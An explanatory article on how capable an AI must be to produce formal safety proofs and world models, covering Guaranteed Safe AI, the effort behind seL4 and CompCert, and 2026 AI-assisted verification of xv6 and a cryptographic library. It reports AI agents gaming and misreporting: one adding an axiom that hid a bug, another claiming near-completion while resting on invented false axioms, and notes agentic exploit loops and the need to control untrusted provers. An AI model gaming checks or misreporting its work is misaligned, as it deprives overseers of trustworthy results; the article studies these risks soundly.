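# How capable an AI must be to produce formal safety proofs and world models

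## What must an AI produce for a provable-safety scheme, and why does its capability matter?

Under provable safety, developers let an AI system act only when they have a mathematical proof that it will stay within stated limits. Today, developers rely mostly on tests, running a model on many examples and looking for failures. Tests cover only the examples that were run, while a proof can cover every case, provided someone first describes the cases mathematically.

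*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of provable-safety proposals, which it calls Guaranteed Safe AI. Each has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-authors Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber drew a comparison with bridges. Ammann said that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now give a calibrated probability that a particular bridge will fail under a stated load, and the aim is to have similar figures for an AI that helps run, say, a power grid.

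A provable-safety scheme needs a world model, a specification and a proof. For all but small systems, the proposals rely on AI to write much of this material, so the approach depends on how capable the AI must be and whether an AI that capable is itself dangerous.

### A tank, a pump and a proof

A toy example illustrates each part. A controller runs a pump that fills a 100-litre tank. Once a minute it checks the water level, and if it is 90 litres or less, the controller pumps in 5 litres. People can draw water at any time.

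The world model is the equation $h_{t+1} = h_t + u_t - d_t$, where $h_t$ is the water level at minute $t$, $u_t$ is the water pumped in and $d_t \ge 0$ is the water drawn off. The controller sets $u_t = 5$ when $h_t \le 90$ and $u_t = 0$ otherwise. The specification is that $h_t \le 100$ for every $t$.

The proof is by induction. Assume the tank starts at 100 litres or less, and suppose it is still within that limit at minute $t$. If the level is at most 90, the next level is at most 95. If the level is above 90, the pump stays off and the level cannot rise. Either way, the next level is within the limit, and so is every later one, whatever the demand. If the model includes chance, such as a valve that sticks open with a known probability, the certificate would be an upper bound on the probability of overflow.

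### What the kernel does

A careful reader can check a proof this short. For long proofs, people use software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, in which they write definitions, statements and proofs in something like a programming language. Each proof assistant has a kernel, a small program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of a fixed logic and accepts or rejects the whole proof. The software around the kernel can be large and complicated, and much of it helps users construct proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody needs to trust this surrounding software, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces.

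An AI that writes proofs is in the same position as the automation. Even if it is careless or dishonest, a false proof from it should still fail the check. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a hardware project that used Lean and in which no human reviewed any of the proofs. Trust rested on the kernel and the statement, "never on the model that produced the proof". People only had to ask whether the proof had passed the check and whether the statement was the one they meant.

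A kernel checks only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) makes this point about theorems in statistics, and it also applies to the tank. There, the kernel checks that if the level obeys the equation, demand is never negative, and the tank starts at or below 100 litres, then the level never exceeds 100 litres.

Kernels are also programs, so they can have bugs. The worst are soundness bugs, which *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines as bugs that let false statements through. According to Lean's release notes (2026), its developers fixed one in July 2026 that a malicious program could use to get any theorem accepted, and the September notes list three more. Checking a proof with independently written kernels reduces the risk, since two of them are unlikely to share a bug.

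### Finding a proof and checking one

The tank proof took no ingenuity, but a small change to the plumbing makes it harder. Suppose a long pipe delays each 5 litres of water by a minute. Let $q_t$ be the water in the pipe, which starts empty. Now $h_{t+1} = h_t + q_t - d_t$, and $q_{t+1}$ is 5 if $h_t \le 90$ and 0 otherwise. The tank still never overflows, but the old proof fails because its assumption, $h_t \le 100$, is too weak. It doesn't exclude a full tank with 5 litres in the pipe, a state that never arises but would lead to 105.

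The solution is to prove a stronger claim, $h_t + q_t \le 100$. If the level is at most 90, the next total is at most 90 + 5 + 5 = 100. If the level is above 90, the pump sends nothing and the total cannot grow. These two cases are easy to check, but coming up with $h_t + q_t$ is hard, and a proof about a real program may need a great many such ideas.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, give the gap a general form. Let $R(a, w)$ hold when $w$ is a valid proof of the statement $a$; a program can always decide this in finitely many steps. A statement $a$ is provable if some $w$ satisfies $R(a, w)$, so finding one such $w$ is enough. Kang and Kim model the AI as a proposer, a function $\pi(a, k)$ that returns the $k$-th candidate proof of $a$, with a budget $b(a)$ on the number of tries. A "yes" from the loop of proposer and checker is always correct, however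 bad the proposer, but a failure to find a proof need not mean that none exists. In any logic where no procedure can sort the provable statements from the rest, the loop gives up on infinitely many provable statements, whatever computable proposer and budget it uses.

Proof search therefore needs no intelligence in principle. A program that lists every possible text in order and hands each one to the kernel will eventually find a proof of anything that has one. Nobody would consider this program dangerous, but it would take far too long to be useful, because an alphabet of 100 symbols gives $10^{2000}$ texts of 1,000 characters. A capable generator puts the candidates in a better order, so that a proof turns up after a feasible amount of computation. Unless the kernel has a bug, a weak generator can leave its users without a certificate but can't give them a false one.

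The gap can be very wide. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a foundational unsolved problem in mathematics, with help from the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that he offered roughly 17 million lines of Lean, which no human could digest. A day later the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

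### Three jobs, one of which a kernel can check

An AI in a provable-safety scheme might do any of three jobs: search for a proof of a statement that is already fixed, write the specification, or build the world model. (It might also write the controller, but once the other pieces are in place a proof covers the controller too.)

Proof search is the job whose output a kernel can check completely, provided the statement being proved stays fixed. *The Equational Theories Project* warns that some AI tools in code editors may edit the statements of theorems and the definitions beneath them. An AI that could quietly redefine the tank's capacity as 1,000 litres could easily prove that the tank never overflows, even though the real tank still might. A scheme therefore has to prevent the prover from changing the statement or its definitions.

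The kernel can do less with specifications. It can confirm that a specification is well formed, and people can ask for proofs of facts about it, such as that a level of 101 litres violates it. But the logic cannot establish whether the specification expresses what people want. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* gives the example of a proof assistant whose definition of integer multiplication does not represent multiplication. A theorem that uses the definition would still check, but it would mean something else.

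Some specifications are easy to write, such as "the program does not crash." *ProofStudio* (2026) cites a report that Claude produced Rocq-checked proofs of such properties for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, under explicit assumptions about execution and bounds on the inputs. Most of what people want from software is harder to specify. In *Cyber Defence*, a newspaper article on companies that use AI to verify code, Metz notes that someone must specify how an application should behave before any AI can prove that it behaves that way, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

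World models are even harder to verify. Kang and Kim argue that empirical claims cannot have a verifier like the one for proofs, because the right answer depends on the world rather than on mathematical definitions. A machine can check that a prediction follows from recorded data and stated assumptions, but this doesn't establish that the data and assumptions represent the world correctly. If rain falls into the open tank, $d_t$ is in effect negative, and the tank can overflow even though its proof is still valid.

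A world model can contain errors even when it describes something much easier to model than weather or people. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof, written with AI agents, about the small operating system xv6 running on a RISC-V processor. The processor's formal description serves as the world model. Although engineers designed RISC-V and specified it in a written standard, the team found a bug in the formal description. A proof checker would have accepted theorems about the faulty processor just as it would theorems about the correct one.

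In practice, one AI often does several jobs. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker for code that runs inside the Linux operating system. Its developers directed Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which helped with the checker, its soundness proof, the small language used to express it and the experiments that tested it. They write that they do not rely on the AI tools for the correctness of the proofs, since Lean checks every one. That is fair for the proofs, but the link to the C code also rests on two axioms about external functions and inline assembly, which readers have to judge for themselves because Lean does not check whether axioms are true.

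### Small, cheap, specialised, trusted

If a weaker model could do this work, much of the worry about it would go away. But "weaker" is often used for four different properties. A model is small if it has few parameters, the numbers set by training. It is cheap if it costs little per solved problem. It is specialised if its makers trained it mainly to write formal proofs. It is trusted if someone has judged it very unlikely to cause serious harm, either because it is too weak or because it is well enough understood.

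None of these properties implies another. A small model that needs ten thousand attempts to prove a theorem can cost more to run than a large model that succeeds on its second attempt. A laboratory can train a huge model only on proofs. Competition can lower the price of a dangerous model without making it less dangerous, and people can come to trust a model through years of study even if it is still large and expensive to run.

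Of these terms, "specialised" and "trusted" are the easiest to confuse. Leanstral 1.5 is a free model that Mistral AI built for work in Lean. Mistral says it solves 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*. Mistral trained it mainly for mathematics, yet it found five previously unknown bugs in a test on 57 open-source code repositories. Both maintainers and attackers want to know about such bugs. Five bugs are weak evidence of danger, but they show that a specialised prover's other abilities need measuring before anyone calls it trusted.

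"Trusted" has two meanings in this field. A trusted kernel is one that people rely on to be correct, while a trusted model, in the sense used here, is one they rely on to be harmless. A trusted model may still be very bad at writing proofs.

### The fork

If trusted models can do all three jobs well enough, builders can put a provable-safety scheme in place before anyone has dangerous AI, or without ever using dangerous AI. But if the work takes a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and such models have dangerous capabilities, builders must run the kind of AI they wanted the scheme to make safe before the scheme is in place. They then need another way to control that AI while it writes the proofs.

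The worry has a concrete basis in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim point out that the OpenAI agents responsible ran the same kind of loop as OpenAI's theorem-proving system, in which a model proposes candidates, a mechanical check tests each one, and the loop keeps those that pass. The theorem-proving system's candidates were proofs, while the agents' were exploits, programs that make a system do something it is meant never to do.

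Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI have argued that an automated theorem prover could be very powerful without having dangerous capabilities, but sceptics mostly object to the world model. In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic considered a scheme that must decide whether code is safe to run. Its world model would have to distinguish ordinary code from code that exploits an unknown flaw, or else forbid all code. The critic thought this "probably requires nearly as much intelligence as our AI has". Building a world model that predicts as well as the AI itself would, in the critic's view, very likely be unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labour, though a weaker approach might still achieve something. The plan still seemed roughly reasonable to the critic as a highly ambitious research project for AIs, though it would seem less so to anyone who doubts that people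 can use that much AI labour safely.

A defender replied that a world model need only predict the variables that the specification mentions. A cryptographer can prove a protocol secure without modeling the people who use it, and the tank's model leaves out why people want water. The defender also expected help from "ASL-2/3 AI", meaning models at the lower levels of Anthropic's risk scale. The critic answered that a variable that matters for safety can depend on almost anything else in the world, so predicting it may be as hard as predicting the rest. The critic seems right about open-ended specifications such as "cause no harm", and the defender about narrow ones such as "never send data outside this channel". The difficulty of building the world model therefore depends largely on how ambitious a specification the builders need.

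Current practice doesn't show whether trusted models are capable enough for this work or whether it needs more capable, untrusted ones. *Keel* used frontier models, but people with a deadline use the best tool available, so that choice doesn't establish the minimum capability needed. The answer may also differ by task, with trusted models adequate for proof search but not for world models. Some defenders of the approach would reject the choice between the two. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* lists among the approach's aims a way to get "not-fully-trusted AIs to produce highly trusted outputs", which assumes an untrusted author. That aim is reasonable for proofs of a fixed statement because the kernel can check them, but specifications and world models would need some other basis for trust.

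## How much human effort have large verified systems taken?

Before AI could write long proofs, a few teams recorded how long it took people to write them. Those records are good evidence of how much work a large proof involves, but weaker evidence of how capable an AI must be to do the same work.

The most detailed records are for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in Isabelle that its 8,700 lines of C always behave as a 4,900-line specification allows. It follows that seL4 never crashes, that every call to it finishes, and that no malformed request can subvert it. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The proof is 165,000 lines long, or 200,000 with libraries and generated proofs.

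Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) that the proof of the seL4 microkernel took 20.5 person-years, including 11 on seL4 itself and 9 on general tools and libraries. Designing and programming the microkernel took only 2.2 person-years. The team later spent about 8.5 more person-years on further proofs, including proofs that seL4 enforces access control and confidentiality and that the compiled program matches the C code.

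CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into instructions for a processor. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, reports 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years of work. He proved that for every source program $S$, compiled program $C$ and behaviour $B$ other than a crash or similar error,

$$\mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C) \;\wedge\; S \Downarrow B \;\Rightarrow\; C \Downarrow B.$$

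By CompCert's correctness theorem, if the compiler turns $S$ into $C$, and $S$ runs with behaviour $B$, then $C$ also runs with behaviour $B$. The theorem did not cover the parser, the assembler or the linker. When other researchers later tested compilers on random programs, they found CompCert bugs only in the unverified front end and in the description of the hardware.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to bring similar assurance to vehicles in its HACMS programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of a commercial quadcopter. After 16 months, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The researchers proved that the software is memory-safe, which rules out many common attacks, and that it drops any malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved that the motor controller eventually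 acts on every valid message that reaches the copter. Professional attackers who were given the source code and six weeks failed to break in.

### What the ratios leave out

For seL4 and CompCert one can divide proof by code, and labour by code.

| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | Proof lines per line of code | Person-years per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, work specific to it | 8,700 | 165,000 | 11 | 19 | 1.3 |
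| seL4, with tools and libraries | 8,700 | 200,000 | 20.5 | 23 | 2.4 |
| CompCert | 5,900 | 32,000 | 3 | 5.4 | 0.5 |

CompCert looks far cheaper, but its figures count different things from seL4's. Its code is in Coq's own programming language, which is easier to reason about than C, and its three person-years include writing the compiler. The code and proof figures for CompCert also come from percentages, since Leroy gives 14% of the Coq text as compiler and 76% as proof. (The other 10% defines the languages involved.)

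The HACMS copter doesn't belong in the table. Its sixteen months are calendar time for several organisations, and much of the code was written in Ivory, a restricted language for producing memory-safe C. The project also proved only three security properties of 80,000 lines of code, which is a different job from fully verifying 8,700 lines. None of the three concerns how well the copter flies.

Published comparisons can contain the same error. Fisher and colleagues list seL4 at 13 person-years and 480,000 lines of proof, which works out to 48 lines of proof per line of code. But the 480,000 lines include specifications and the later security proofs, while the 13 person-years cover only the microkernel and its original proof. They also list RockSalt, a verified sandbox, at 100 lines of code and 10,000 lines of proof, a ratio of 100.

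microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post by the seL4 co-author Gernot Heiser, calls the proof-to-code ratio meaningless. His example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. One could prove only that the output is in increasing order, but a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. One could add that every number in the output must occur in the input, but then a function could turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification also says that each number occurs equally often in both lists. The code is the same in every case, while the proof grows with each condition.

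Fisher and colleagues offer two reasons why seL4 took more effort than CompCert. First, a compiler is correct if its output behaves like its input, but there is no similarly short definition of a correct microkernel. Second, compilers work in separate passes, so Leroy could prove each pass correct on its own, while almost every part of seL4 depends on almost every other.

### Where the person-years went

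Much of the labour in such proofs goes into invariants, statements that stay true however long a program runs. A short loop shows why they are needed:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + 2*i + 1
    i = i + 1
```

The loop adds up the first $n$ odd numbers, and `total` ends as $n^2$. `total` equals $n^2$ only at the end, so we can't prove this by checking it at each pass. The invariant that works is `total` $= i^2$. It holds at the start because $0 = 0^2$. If it holds before a pass, the pass makes `total` equal to $i^2 + 2i + 1 = (i+1)^2$ and raises $i$ by one, so it still holds afterwards. The loop stops when $i = n$, so `total` is then $n^2$. Someone has to think of the invariant, but the remaining steps are algebra. The tank example also had an invariant, $h_t + q_t \le 100$.

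The seL4 team proved more than 150 invariants. A simple one is that in certain lists, each item points to the next and the next points back. Any code that writes to memory could break such a list, so the team had to show that no operation in the microkernel does. The hardest invariants justify shortcuts. For example, before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it makes one quick check that the block's access token has no "children" in a tree of tokens. To prove that this check ensures nothing still points into the block, the team had to show that every object in use has a token, that every token for an object inside the block descends from the block's own token, and that references between objects can be traced in both directions.

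The first stage of the seL4 proof linked the abstract specification to a detailed design and took 8 person-years, 80% of it spent on invariants. The second stage linked the design to the C code and took just under 3 person-years. Invariants therefore took about 6.4 of the 11 person-years specific to seL4. The published accounts don't divide those 6.4 person-years between thinking of the invariants and proving that every operation preserves them.

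Writing seL4's specifications took much less time, four months for the abstract one and three for setting up the translation that produced the detailed one. But the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one. Roughly half of these fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. Some of the work of specifying seL4 was therefore counted as proof effort.

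Some of the 9 person-years spent on tools and libraries would not have to be repeated. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new microkernel would take 6 person-years, or 8 including building the microkernel itself. The 8 person-years are about twice what a standard cost model predicts for ordinary engineering. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) puts verification at about five times the cost of good ordinary engineering. The twofold estimate assumes a repeat that nobody had yet carried out, and the fivefold estimate is closer to what the team actually spent.

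### Paying again when the code changes

A proof holds for only one version of a program, so changes to the program require further verification. Small optimisations that took the seL4 team a day to write took two or three days to verify, and a simple new system call took less than a week. Adding interrupts and memory page tables took several months, and verifying them took another 1.5 to 2 person-years.

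The size of a code change was a poor predictor of the effort needed to re-verify it. One new feature, a single-use token for replying to a message, changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to re-verify, 17% of the original proof effort. The tokens could be created and destroyed in places where the old invariants ruled this out, so the team had to repair those invariants and prove them again across the microkernel. A later redesign of the scheduler took nine person-months for similar reasons. However, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, which is normally a large part of maintenance.

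### How proof size grows

How fast the work grows with system size matters for verifying systems larger than seL4. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) found that longer code in seL4 went with longer formal specifications. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, by Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, then examined 15,018 lemmas (the intermediate results from which a large proof is built) from seL4 and a public archive of Isabelle work. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, the study found a consistent quadratic relationship between the length of a statement and the length of its proof, so a statement twice as long tends to need a proof about four times as long.

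This result is about single lemmas, and applying it to whole systems is a further step. The sizes given in Heiser's post allow a rough test. SeKVM, a verified program for running virtual machines, has 1,700 lines of specification and 24,000 of proof. If proof length grows with the square of specification length, seL4 should have about 200,000 lines of proof, which is close to the actual 165,000. The same calculation predicts about 16,000 lines for a third system, CertiKOS, which has 1,400 lines of specification, but its proof has 95,000. The rule is off by a factor of about six on one of the two systems, so it isn't much use for forecasting.

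Quadratic growth would explain why engineers like to divide systems up. If the effort is proportional to $S^2$ for a specification of length $S$, then $k$ independent parts of equal size take effort proportional to $k(S/k)^2 = S^2/k$, so dividing a system into ten parts would reduce the effort to a tenth. In practice the parts need extra specification where they meet, and someone must prove that they work together. Heiser doubts that anyone could divide seL4 this way. HACMS avoided part of the problem by verifying less. Its second-phase copter ran on seL4, with an unverified copy of Linux isolated from the critical code, and attackers with full control of that Linux could not disrupt the flight.

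### From person-years to AI capability

Eleven person-years of labour could consist of many easy steps, which a cheap, less capable model might take over, or of a few ideas that only a very capable model would have.

One proof in CompCert required both a key idea and much routine work. It covers the compiler pass that assigns a program's many temporary values to the processor's few registers. To prove the pass correct, Leroy needed a relation between the program before and after it. The relation that works requires a value to equal the contents of its assigned register only while the program may still read that value. Requiring equality for every value at all times fails because several values can share a register at different times. Leroy calls the rest of the proof "a routine case inspection". These cases take up far more of the proof than the relation, which can be stated in one line.

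The seL4 figures also suggest that much of the time went into the sheer volume of proof. The team produced about 14,000 lines of proof per person-year in the first stage, which contained most of the deep reasoning, and about 18,000 in the second, where the bugs were mostly typos and misreadings. If hard ideas had been the main limit on speed, the gap should have been much wider. This is weak evidence, though, because checking one hard invariant against every operation can take thousands of routine lines.

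Software without general intelligence can do some of the work. Fisher and colleagues cite a test of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true and that do much of the automatic work in verification. On the same machine, the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds. A 25-fold speedup like this saves human effort without making the solver more dangerous.

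Other parts of the work look harder to give to a weak model. For the reply tokens, someone had to work out which of many connected facts a small change had broken, and that takes an understanding of the whole system more than it takes a brilliant idea. Building the framework took design judgment, and a proof assistant cannot check whether a library will be convenient to use.

A model that handles only routine steps also can't finish a proof alone, because the final theorem depends on every lemma. If a proof had 10,000 lemmas and a model could prove 95% of them, 500 would remain, probably including those that people found hardest. In 2017 Klein and colleagues wrote that even fully automatic provers needed people to supply things such as invariants. AI agents have since helped to verify the small operating system xv6, so this may no longer be true. But a weaker model could still handle the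 routine steps while a person or a stronger model supplies the difficult invariants.

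## How far has AI cut the cost of verifying large software, and what is forecast?

In 2026 several teams had AI agents write large proofs and recorded the cost. The most ambitious is the proof of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT published it in September in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* and revised it in October. They used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models edit files and run programs. Verifying the core of xv6, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, took 102 days.

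For comparison, the work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't report their hours, but if both had worked on xv6 every day, they would have spent 204 person-days, about a twentieth as much. Not all of that reduction is due to AI, because the proof builds on Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that researchers have been improving since 2015, and on an existing formal description of the RISC-V processor. The plan for the file system also follows an earlier project.

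The finished work contains about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Agents wrote 1.27 million of them and other tools generated the rest. About 725,000 lines concern the core of xv6, which is 109 lines of Rocq for each line of code, compared with 19 lines of proof for seL4. Rocq checks the proofs, so few people will ever read them. To know exactly what the main theorem means, a person has to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and a processor description of about 21,000 lines.

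### What the xv6 theorem covers

The main theorem restricts what the system can print on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, it can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also covers `cat`, `grep`, pipes between commands, and files that must survive a power cut. To prove it, the project had to show that xv6 shares eight processor cores correctly, loads programs from disk and recovers from crashes.

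Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved all this about the compiled program, so they didn't have to assume that the compiler is correct. The price was a great deal of tedious detail. At one point xv6 divides a number $\delta$ by 360. The compiler could tell that $\delta$ is a multiple of 360, so it replaced the slow division with a shift and a multiplication:

$$\frac{\delta}{360} = \frac{\delta}{8} \cdot M \bmod 2^{64}, \qquad \text{where } 45M \equiv 1 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

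This works because $\delta/8 = 45k$ for some $k$, and multiplying $45k$ by $M$ gives $k$. The xv6 proof has to justify this trick, along with thousands of processor instructions.

Concurrency is harder, because any core may change memory that another core is using. Iris handles this through ownership. A proof may use a piece of memory only while it owns it, and no two proofs can own the same piece at once. Take a counter protected by a lock. Let $P$ stand for ownership of the counter, and let $l$ be the memory cell that records whether the lock is taken. The lock's invariant is

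$$\exists v.\; l \mapsto v \,*\, \big((v = 0 * P) \lor v = 1\big),$$

where $*$ means "and, separately". Either the cell contains 0 and the lock owns the counter, or it contains 1 and some core has taken ownership. A core that acquires the lock becomes the counter's only owner, so the proof about that core can ignore all the others.

Checking ownership also exposed bugs. Two routines in xv6 write to the console port, one for programs and one for the system's own messages. The project proved each routine correct but could not combine the proofs, because each required its own routine to own the port. The conflict revealed a real bug, since the port's buffer could overflow if both routines wrote at once. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the core and one in `grep`.

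The theorem restricts what xv6 may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a frozen machine would satisfy it, although the real system does respond. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove liveness, for example that every program eventually gets a turn, or non-interference, which would rule out one program learning another's data. The seL4 team later proved confidentiality for its system.

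The theorem also depends on a hardware model, part of which the two authors built themselves. They compared it with an emulator, a RISC-V board and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies in 77 tests. Many were harmless, but in one, the model completed disk requests in the order they arrived, while the emulator sometimes reordered them. Fixing this required changes to both the model and the proofs about the disk driver.

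### What the two authors had to do themselves

The surviving logs contain 6,058 prompts from the two authors, about 60 a day, and roughly 9% of the sessions are missing. The median prompt was 13 words long, and many were as simple as "finish the consoleintr proof". The long prompts were mostly about design, with the authors choosing an abstraction for the agents to use or rejecting one an agent had proposed.

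The agents' main weakness was abstraction. When they verified the file system, they reasoned directly about the bytes in each disk block, and their specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them introduce files, directories and a directory tree as mathematical objects. The agents also did badly at deciding which part of the system should own which memory, but once someone had settled that, they were effective at proving the individual functions.

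Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas and special cases without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich partly blame themselves, because in each case they had not fully understood the problem they were setting. They stopped the agent, threw away its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each.

AI agents may soon do some of this design work. One agent was stuck for about two days while adapting part of the file system to a more realistic model of memory. The researchers, not the agents, thought of having its plan reviewed, and they asked two other agents to do it. The three agents passed a design document back and forth about ten times in a few hours and found the flaws in the design. The original agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

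The agents also needed supervision. One that could not prove a function correct changed the xv6 code and added an axiom, which hid a bug it had not noticed. Late in the project, the authors discovered that their theorem about crash safety did not cover recovery from a crash at all, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents after every reboot. Rocq had accepted the theorem because its proof was valid. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but neither author had read that far, and they found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

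The agents ran for 2,153 hours in total. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting several servers cost extra. Subscriptions have a flat price, so the same computation would probably cost more for a customer who pays by use. The $3,000 also leaves out the researchers' time, which was probably the largest cost.

### Repairing proofs after a change

Later changes to seL4 took a lot of work to verify, about a person-year for one small feature. The xv6 project updated its proofs for a new version of the code 26 times. The proofs are about compiled bytes, so even a small edit to the source could shift addresses throughout the program and break many proofs. The median update took 35 minutes of an agent's time and two human prompts. The 25 updates with surviving logs took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the agents' time.

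Most of these repairs were mechanical, so they are a poor comparison for the seL4 feature, where the effort came from broken invariants. The slowest update, in which a new check in the code changed a specification as well as the addresses, took 12.2 hours. One change to the processor description forced the agents to revise the proofs about page tables and took 10.9 hours. With agents, routine maintenance now takes very little effort, but changes to the underlying design still take more, as they did for seL4.

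### Did Aria find its proofs or remember them?

A second project tested how well an agent does without anyone guiding it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, July 2026) describes Aria, which consists of Claude Code and a harness. A harness is the program around a model that gives it tools, returns the checker's errors and controls when it retries. Aria's harness allows up to 30 retries per lemma and rejects any edit that drops the target lemma or assumes it as an axiom.

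The main test used the four core modules of Iris, the library that the xv6 proof also depends on. Kan and colleagues deleted the proof of each lemma, kept the statement and had Aria write a new proof. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours of model time, 79% of them on the first attempt. The hardest took 4.7 hours. Aria also proved all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages, of which earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

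Iris has been public for more than a decade, so the model, Claude Opus 4.7, had very probably seen these proofs in training. Aria ran without internet access or the files' edit history, so it could not look the proofs up, but the model could still have recalled them from training. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, Aria's proofs differ from the originals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they don't measure how different the proofs are, and a remembered argument can be written in other words. However, in the logs the agent repeatedly looks for similar lemmas in the source files and adapts their proofs, as a person without the originals would.

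To address the problem, Kan and colleagues also tried 72 lemmas from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean. Nobody had yet translated these files, so there were no Lean proofs to remember. Aria proved all 72 in under two hours, 90% of them on the first attempt. This rules out copying Lean text, but the original Iris includes published Rocq proofs of the same mathematics, which the model may have remembered and translated. The modules were also fairly easy, since Aria needed about half as long per lemma on their Rocq versions as on Iris as a whole.

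The xv6 project is better evidence that agents can write proofs without recalling earlier ones, because no earlier proof of a complete Unix-like system existed. But humans guided those agents constantly, whereas Aria worked alone. No project discussed here has verified a large system without an earlier proof or human help with the design.

Aria also had an advantage unrelated to memory, because experts had already divided Iris into thousands of lemmas, each fairly close to the ones before it. Choosing the lemmas is a good deal of the work of proving a theorem. The Lean version divides the same material more finely than the Rocq version, into 72 lemmas instead of 49, and Aria's success rate on the first attempt was 90% in Lean and 76% in Rocq. The change of proof assistant may explain part of the difference.

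### Half a day and $467

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) reported in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* that their system, CryptoProver, took 11.4 hours and $466.99 to verify a library that the messaging app Signal uses. Three people at the Beneficial AI Foundation took five months to produce the verification that the paper used as its human reference.

The proof that AI produced for under $500 covers curve25519-dalek, a library that supplies only the arithmetic on which some of Signal's encryption relies. It shows that this arithmetic meets its specification, but it doesn't cover Signal's protocol for exchanging messages or whether an attacker could learn a key by timing the program.

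The comparison with five months is also loose, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The five months are calendar time, and nobody recorded the hours worked. CryptoProver also started with much of the job done. People had supplied the top-level contracts, which state what each public function requires and guarantees, along with a library of arithmetic facts that included 48 axioms. They had also split the task into parts and chosen the order for proving them. The agent wrote everything between the contracts and the library. Its proofs had about half as many lines as the human ones, and more than half of its proof functions had no human counterpart.

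The $467 run followed a failed campaign on the same library that cost $1,452. In that campaign, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of what was needed, but a manual audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had invented, ten of them false. One axiom in effect asserted that any string of bytes is the correct encoding of any point on the curve. The instructions told the agent not to add axioms, but no program enforced this. A program did enforce the ban on changing the specification, and that rule held throughout. Sun and colleagues therefore added more automatic checks, including one that rejects new axioms. The finished system has eight of these checks, which they call gates.

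A run of the same model without CryptoProver's harness cost $1,117 and left seven errors, although the model reported that it had finished. The harness therefore mattered a great deal, but the team had tuned it on the library they used for the test, and they warn that the results may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar code. It is somewhat reassuring that, in a second test, CryptoProver verified a previously unverified implementation of the cipher ChaCha20 in 15 minutes for $4.14. However, that job was much smaller, and people wrote the specification from a published standard.

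### Is verification about to become cheap?

According to Metz, &Truth and other companies are building AI that could verify software in hours or days. Clark Barrett, a co-founder of &Truth, expects this because, he says, AI has recently proved major open conjectures in mathematics and the same methods apply to software. He also co-wrote the CryptoProver paper, so the forecast and some of the best evidence for it come from the same people.

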